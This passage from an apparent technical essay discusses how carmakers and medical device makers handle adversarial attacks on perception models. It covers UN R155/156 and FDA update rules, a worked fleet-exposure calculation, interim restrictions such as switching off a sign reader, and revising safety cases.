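Carmakers and their suppliers have sometimes said that a published perception attack is not a serious problem. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab put small stickers on a road surface and made a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern because the driver could take over at any time. In 2020 the security company McAfee used a strip of tape to make the cameras in older Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85. The camera supplier, Mobileye, replied that the altered sign could also confuse a person and that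 autonomous vehicles would not rely on cameras alone.

Both replies rely on something outside the model to prevent harm. This kind of argument is reasonable, but Tesla's fails for a car with no driver, and Mobileye's works only if the other sensors and the map catch the error.

### Changing the software in an approved vehicle

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates and how manufacturers manage them, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. Before releasing an update, a carmaker must assess whether it affects any approved system. If it does, the carmaker may need the authority to extend the approval. A retrained sign reader could affect an approved system if it supplies the speed limit for legally required speed assistance. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

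UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a new series of amendments to UN R156 by 42 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*) in November 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*, 2025). Manufacturers may have to change their update management systems to comply. An April 2026 proposal would revise the accompanying non-mandatory guidance, which covers security and safeguards for over-the-air updates (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2026).

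Regulation 156 covers how carmakers manage updates. Regulation 155 requires them to deal with threats within a "reasonable timeframe" but doesn't set a number of days. A draft clarifying the scope of Regulation 155 is due for a vote in March 2027. Until regulators settle whether a sticker on a stop sign counts as a cyber threat, a carmaker could argue that this deadline does not apply.

### Changing an approved medical model

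The FDA's 2016 postmarket guidance is more specific about time. It remains relevant, and the February 2026 guidance on new applications is meant to supplement it, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). Under the 2016 guidance, a manufacturer decides whether a risk is controlled (acceptable) or uncontrolled (unacceptable) based on how easily someone could exploit the weakness and how badly a patient could be hurt.

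Companies normally have to report uncontrolled risks to the FDA. The agency does not intend to enforce this if nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm, and the company warns users within 30 days, distributes a fix within 60, and shares the information through an industry organisation. By law, companies must also patch known unacceptable weaknesses on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

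The FDA usually does not review routine security patches before companies release them. A check that rejects scans with the wrong digital fingerprint might well count as one. But retraining a mammogram classifier can change its answers on ordinary scans, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new application.

A company can make changes without a new application for each one if it specifies them in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the original device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company has to set the pass marks for the tests in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

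A plan might allow the company to retrain its classifier against new pixel attacks, provided that the new version finds as many cancers on unaltered scans and resists every earlier attack as well as before. A plan for an attack that nobody has named would be harder to write. The company could describe only the retraining procedure, but the FDA might find that too vague. The agency encourages companies to discuss proposed plans with its reviewers early, and a company would have good reason to do so with such an open-ended plan.

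### How long a fleet stays exposed

Three hours of fine-tuning is a small part of the time that customers spend at risk. Suppose an attack on a driverless car's sign reader begins on day 0. A fix becomes available on day D and immediately reaches a share s of the N cars, while the rest receive it on day E. The total exposure in vehicle-days is

N × D + N × (1 − s) × (E − D)

Suppose a new attack against a fleet of 100,000 cars appears on day 0. The company notices it on day 20 and releases a fix on day 60, which reaches 80 percent of the cars over the air. The other 20,000 cars wait for a workshop visit on day 150. The exposure is 6 million vehicle-days before the fix and 1.8 million after it, or 7.8 million in all.

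Suppose also that attackers make one attempt per 100,000 vehicle-days, that every attempt fools the reader, and that 5 percent of these errors get past the car's other checks. The table compares four responses.

| Response | Vehicle-days exposed | Expected dangerous events |
|---|---|---|
| Fix on day 60, reaching 80% of cars | 7.80 million | 3.9 |
| Fix on day 60, reaching 95% of cars | 6.45 million | 3.2 |
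| Fix on day 30, reaching 80% of cars | 5.40 million | 2.7 |
| Reader switched off on day 20 in 80% of cars | 4.60 million | 2.3 |

In every row, the 20 days before anyone notices the attack account for 2 million vehicle-days of exposure, and only better monitoring can shorten that period. In the last row, more than half of the exposure comes from cars the company cannot update over the air. The calculation assumes a steady rate of attack, but the rate would probably rise once somebody published the method.

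### When to restrict or withdraw the function

Switching off the reader also adds risk, because it finds temporary signs that are missing from the map. A useful test from the FDA's guidance is that an interim measure should not add more risk than the original weakness. With the numbers above, leaving the reader on causes one dangerous event per 2 million vehicle-days. If the reader prevents an equally serious event every 500,000 vehicle-days, the company should leave it on. If attack attempts become ten times as common, they cause an event every 200,000 vehicle-days, and switching the reader off is safer.

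The company can often restrict the sign reader instead. It could have its cars ignore any sign that shows a higher speed limit than the map does, or keep them away from the affected streets. If the attack uses a pulsed lamp, which works best in the dark, the company could stop driving at night. These measures can begin before the developers understand the attack well enough to train against it.

In one FDA example, a company tells hospitals to disconnect a device from the network until a patch is ready. Disconnecting a mammogram classifier that receives its scans over the network may amount to withdrawing it. Radiologists would then have more scans to read and might find fewer cancers, so a published attack may not justify withdrawal if it requires access to the hospital's archive that few people have. Evidence that someone has altered scans in the archive would be much more serious. Radiologists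 would still be reading the altered scans with the classifier switched off, so the hospital would have to find clean copies or call patients back.

### Revising the safety case

A new attack that works on the product undermines the claim that the model resists tampering. The company should mark that claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported on the day it learns of the attack. While developers work on a fix, the company needs an interim argument that the product is safe under the restrictions in force. If it cannot make one, it has to withdraw the function.

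The revised case then needs fresh test results for the new attack and all the old ones, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's defenses against earlier attacks. It also needs tests on attacks left out of the update, because the CIFAR-10 model became weaker against ℓ∞ attacks when its developers patched it against warping. In the fleet example, 20,000 cars would still be running the old software three months after the fix, and the safety case for the new version would not cover them.

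The company should also reconsider u, its estimate of how many attacks fall outside its assumptions. Being surprised by the new attack is evidence that u was too low, even though the company can now add that attack to its list. If the company lowers u after every patch just because it knows one more attack, its stated confidence will rise each time it fails to anticipate one.
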